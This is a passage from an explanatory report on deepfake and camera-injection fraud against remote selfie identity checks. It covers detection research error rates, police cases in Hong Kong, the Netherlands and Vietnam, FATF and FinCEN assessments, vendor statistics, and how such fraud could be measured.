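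The researchers used 32,812 sessions, including 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. When they set the software to accept 10% of attacks, it wrongly flagged 14.6% of genuine sessions. It wrongly flagged 68.3% when set to accept 1% of attacks, and 91.7% when set to accept 0.1%. The last result is very uncertain, because 0.1% of the roughly 560 attacks in the test is less than one attack.

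The devices may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. About 42% of the attacks came from Windows computers, compared with 7% of the genuine sessions. Most genuine sessions came from Android phones. Phone and computer cameras respond differently, so the software may partly have learned to recognise the type of device. On the other hand, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report noticeably better performance after training on a larger dataset.

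At the most lenient of the three settings, the check would flag about 14,450 of the 99,000 genuine applicants in the bank example. That is too many to reject, and the researchers recommend combining the check with other defences. The check can't detect injection that doesn't use a virtual camera, or a deepfake shown on a screen to a real camera. A skilled attacker might also falsify the camera's responses.

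Phone motion sensors provide another kind of evidence. People tend to raise the phone for a selfie, hold it steady for about a second afterwards and then tilt it back. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues recorded 375 genuine sequences from 30 people and trained software to recognise this pattern. They used 35 recordings as stand-ins for real injection attacks. The method with the lowest error rate on these still accepted 32.0% of them, while rejecting 2.37% of genuine sequences.

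| Stand-in for an attack | Recordings | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount, facing another screen | 6 | 0% |
| Phone in the hand, facing another screen | 11 | 18.2% |
| Genuine movement, shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds relative to the selfie | 18 | 77.8% |

The overall figure gives each type equal weight. If each recording is given equal weight instead, the software's acceptance rate is 46% (16 of 35). It did worst on the time-shifted recordings, which the researchers included to imitate the timing errors of injected video. All the genuine sequences came from seated people using the same phone model, so performance could be worse among ordinary customers.

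Motion analysis alone can't detect an attacker who injects video while holding the phone normally, because the phone's movement is genuine. An attacker who can falsify the sensor data along with the video could also defeat it. Rantahalvari and colleagues therefore treat motion as supporting evidence, to be combined with other checks.

Using several checks makes it harder for an attacker to get in through one weakness, but the checks' false alarms add up. If a service rejected everyone who failed either the Brno system or the virtual camera check at its lenient setting, it would reject about 24% of genuine users, assuming independent errors. When DHS examined more than 3,000 combinations of products in RIVTD, only 5% correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. A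 service can reject fewer genuine users by responding to a weak warning sign with another check instead of an immediate rejection.

### Deepfakes in the next DHS tests

DHS is extending RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, September 2026). The department invited applications for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for sharing deepfake data. How much the results show about injection attacks will depend on how the testers deliver the deepfakes.

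## How much fraud uses AI-generated faces to pass identity checks?

Nobody has published a reliable figure. Police and courts have documented a handful of cases, and in some of them the generated face was on the identity card while the selfie was genuine. Companies that sell verification report millions of attacks, but these are attacks their software stopped. Laboratory error rates estimate how often an attack succeeds, not how many attacks there are.

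### Police and court cases

Hong Kong police announced their first case in August 2023. A group had used stolen identity cards to apply for loans online from lenders that asked for a picture of the card and a real-time selfie. The South China Morning Post reported that the group used a face-swapping program to imitate the cardholders in at least 20 applications. Only one succeeded, for HK$70,000 (about US$9,000), according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake image scams rise; experts say better detection needed for darker skin*.

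The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* gives wider totals of 54 bank accounts opened and up to 90 loan applications. Lenders granted four of the applications, worth HK$200,000. Both reports can be correct if the group used face swaps for only some of the loans, in which case part of the HK$200,000 usually attributed to deepfakes may have come from loans obtained without them. The failed applications don't prove that the face check worked, since a lender may have rejected the group's false proofs of income. Police found the group through their own intelligence work, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024.

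A second Hong Kong group had far more success. The South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) reports that police accused eight people of using at least 21 lost identity cards to apply for 44 bank accounts. Banks accepted 30 of the applications. The group took out loans and made card purchases worth HK$860,000 through the accounts, and laundered more than HK$1.2 million. Police made the arrests during a citywide crackdown on fraud in April 2025.

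In half of the successful applications, the group had used AI to merge a fraudster's face with the cardholder's and put the result on the card. In the other half, it had replaced the card photo with the fraudster's. Police didn't say how many of the 14 failed applications used each method, so the case doesn't show whether the AI images worked better than plain substitution.

The fraudster then submitted their own selfie. Liveness detection could not flag it, because it showed a real person, and the face matched the altered card. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that banks had no way to verify the faces of all Hongkongers. But the cardholders had reported their cards lost, so checking a register of lost documents, as ENISA recommends, might have stopped all 30 applications.

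Another group used the same method to open 19 accounts and obtain about HK$220,000 in loans and credit, according to *LCQ13*, a Hong Kong Government reply from June 2026. Police arrested 23 people in October 2025, including holders of accounts that had handled more than HK$190 million in criminal proceeds. The police linked that sum to accounts that people had made available to the group, so it does not measure deepfake fraud. Hong Kong now plans to have banks read the card's chip through a government app, which also checks the data against immigration records.

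In the Netherlands, a 34-year-old used stolen identity documents and deepfakes to open 46 accounts through ABN AMRO's mobile app, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *Deepfake KYC fraud exposes the limits of selfie-to-ID checks*. That article draws on iProov (2026), which says the app compared a photo of the document with a selfie. The bank caught the 46 accounts, but iProov, which sells a competing check, asks how many others it missed. The fraudster received a two-and-a-half-year prison sentence, according to van Dijke (2026), *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*.

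Criminals also use generated faces after an account is open. Vietnamese banks require a face check for transfers of 10 million dong (about US$390) or more. A gambling ring hired people to open accounts, then used AI-generated videos of their faces to approve such transfers without them, according to VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*. Hiring the account holders gave the ring an advantage over most impostors. Police froze more than 500 accounts and estimated that the ring had laundered over 1 trillion dong (US$39 million) in about eight months, according to The Nation's *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*. The total may include smaller transfers that needed no face check.

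A later Vietnamese case may be larger. The OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) describes a group that used face-spoofing software to break into existing accounts and trade them. The OECD text is a short, machine-written summary of news reports, so the figure of more than 1,000 accounts needs confirmation from the police or a court.

### Larger frauds without a liveness check

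The most famous deepfake fraud did not involve identity verification. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after joining a video conference with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Police believe the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings. The supposed colleagues had no real interaction with the employee during the meeting, and no software checked whether they were live.

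The three Hong Kong cases above led to about HK$1.3 million in loans and card spending, less than 1% of the loss from that one call. A total for "deepfake fraud" that includes the call is therefore almost useless for measuring fraud against remote face checks. The same is true of a total that includes the €95 million that fraudsters took from the Italian bank Fideuram through AI impersonation and messaging (McConvey, 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*).

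Official publications sometimes mix the two kinds of fraud as well. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* in December 2025. In a case study about synthetic identities and customer checks, the paper describes a US$25 million video-call fraud. More relevantly, the case study also reports that authorities in one unnamed jurisdiction had seen criminals combine features of victims and suspects into "hybrid" identities and open bank accounts with them, much as the Hong Kong groups did.

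### Official assessments and counts

FATF concludes that criminals are increasingly using deepfakes to get past customer checks. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that ready-made tools now let people with little skill impersonate others, while professionals use AI to make more elaborate attacks for organised crime. These are informed judgements from investigators, but FATF gives no figures for cases, attempts or accounts.

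The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has better data, because American banks must send it reports of suspicious activity. FinCEN (2024) observed more reports of suspected deepfakes from 2023 onwards. It also found that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made with AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. FinCEN published no totals, and most of the detail it gave concerns altered or invented pictures on identity documents.

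Banks often found these fakes only when they re-examined the documents from account opening, sometimes because of suspicious payments. They might never have found them if the criminals had used the accounts less conspicuously. FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks as one defence and warns that applicants with false documents may claim repeated technical problems to avoid these checks.

Hong Kong publishes counts, and they are very low. In 2024, a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams in the first quarter. The government replied that police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and May 2024. One was the face-swap loan case, and the other two involved video calls. *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2026), a government paper, reports no deepfake-related scams among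 11,565 technology crimes from January to May 2026.

The zero is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. The group arrested in October 2025 was active from September 2024 to April 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The arrests therefore came about half a year after its last known frauds. Hong Kong police also keep no overall breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities, and an account opened with an altered card could easily be recorded in another category.

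The City of London Police counted 956 AI-linked frauds in 2025/26, up 395% from a small base of 193, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering*. These figures cover all AI-linked fraud, not only attacks on face checks. Some of the increase could come from victims and officers becoming more likely to notice AI and mention it.

### What the vendors count

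In its selfie fraud report for the first half of 2026, the verification company Persona (2026) analysed about 27 million selfies that its software had rejected for reasons related to fraud:

| | Without AI content | With AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attacks | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection attacks | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

Fewer than one in four of the rejected selfies contained AI content. Even among injection attacks, videos of real people were about three times as common as AI selfies. Persona says many of these people were tricked into recording themselves or took payment without fully understanding the purpose. In early 2025, Persona reported that criminals were selling packages of personal data, documents and video selfies for $12.

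All 27 million selfies are from failed attempts. The table omits deepfakes that passed, so the AI share among successful frauds could be much higher or lower than 23.5%. Persona also counts every retry and says that some fraud rings use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks, so the number of people behind the selfies must be far smaller than 27 million.

Some of those people may not be fraudsters. Persona left out selfies rejected for poor light and similar problems, but it treats every other rejection as fraud. Its customers can choose how strict the check is, so a customer who chose a stricter setting would appear to have more fraud. As a hypothetical example, if the software also processed 500 million genuine selfies and wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would add five million selfies to the fraud count.

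The figures also depend on each vendor's customers. Some of Persona's customers ask every user for a selfie, while others ask only users who already look suspicious. Such differences may help explain why vendors' figures vary so widely. Persona recorded about six presentation attacks for every injection attack in early 2026, whereas iProov recorded about one for every five injection attacks in 2022.

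Persona publishes its categories and limitations, but many headline figures come with less explanation. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts identity fraud at 22.49% of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of the year, but that figure covers identity fraud in general, so it isn't a deepfake rate. *Unico responds to 'DIY Deepfakes,' fraud spike with authentication orchestration* (Burt, 2026) reports that the vendor Unico blamed "DIY deepfakes" for a surge in attacks while launching a product against them.

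The number of blocked attacks is a poor guide to fraud. In a hypothetical example, a bank faces 1,000 deepfake attempts in the first year and blocks 950. The table shows two possible outcomes for the second year.

| | First year | Second year: many more crude attempts | Second year: better fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 9,950 | 800 |
| Successful | 50 | 50 | 200 |

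If a bot makes 9,000 attempts that are all detected, the vendor can truthfully report a 947% rise in detected attacks, although successful fraud hasn't changed. If the attackers instead improve their fakes, detected attacks fall by 16% while successful fraud quadruples, so a bank relying on the vendor's figure would miss the increase.

Vendors see traffic nobody else sees, which is a good answer to part of this criticism. Police learn about a fraud after someone has reported it, often months later, and a bank knows only its own applicants. A vendor with customers in many industries can notice a new method within days and see the same face turn up at several companies. Blocked attempts are also evidence of what criminals are trying. Persona's data are therefore useful for comparing methods of attack, provided the software and the customers stay roughly the same between counts.

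### Why counts need common labels

FATF notes that "deepfake" has no universally accepted definition. Persona (2026) counts a face swap as a deepfake but tends to class an entirely AI-generated face as a synthetic face or face morph, though it acknowledges that some people call those deepfakes too. A company could therefore report a large rise or fall in deepfakes by changing which of these it includes.

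The April 2025 Hong Kong case involved 30 bank accounts, but the number of deepfakes recorded would depend on the definition used. Someone who counts all AI-altered faces would record 15 successful deepfakes, while someone who treats merged faces as a separate category would record none. A liveness vendor would also record none, because all the selfies came from live people, and a document specialist would record 30 forged cards.

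*Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud in September 2026 to give the industry common terms for selfie fraud. To make their counts comparable, companies would need to record separately what the false material was, whether it was in the selfie or on the document, how it reached the system and whether the attempt succeeded. They would also need to agree whether ten tries by one person count as one attack or ten. Shared labels would allow different companies' figures to be added together, but the total would still leave out attacks that every company missed.

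### The missing figure

The most useful figure would be the share of remotely opened accounts for which an AI-generated or AI-altered face passed the identity check. Faces in selfies and faces on documents should be counted separately, and the resulting losses reported. Banks hold the necessary records but have little reason to disclose their failures, so a regulator would probably have to collect and publish the results.

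FinCEN could start to measure this fraud using reports from financial institutions. Since November 2024, it has asked them to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in relevant reports, which makes those reports easy to find. FinCEN would have to separate out the cases in which someone had opened an account, because the term also covers deepfake scams against customers and employees, and a report may describe only a suspicion or a failed attempt.

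Even then, the count would include only the frauds that banks had noticed. To estimate the rest, a regulator could have banks pick 10,000 remotely opened accounts at random and ask the holders to prove their identity again, either in person or with a chip document checked against state records. Five confirmed cases would suggest a rate of about 0.05%. If there were none, the rate would probably be below 0.03%. The banks would need to investigate everyone who didn't respond, because impostors have the strongest reason to ignore the request.
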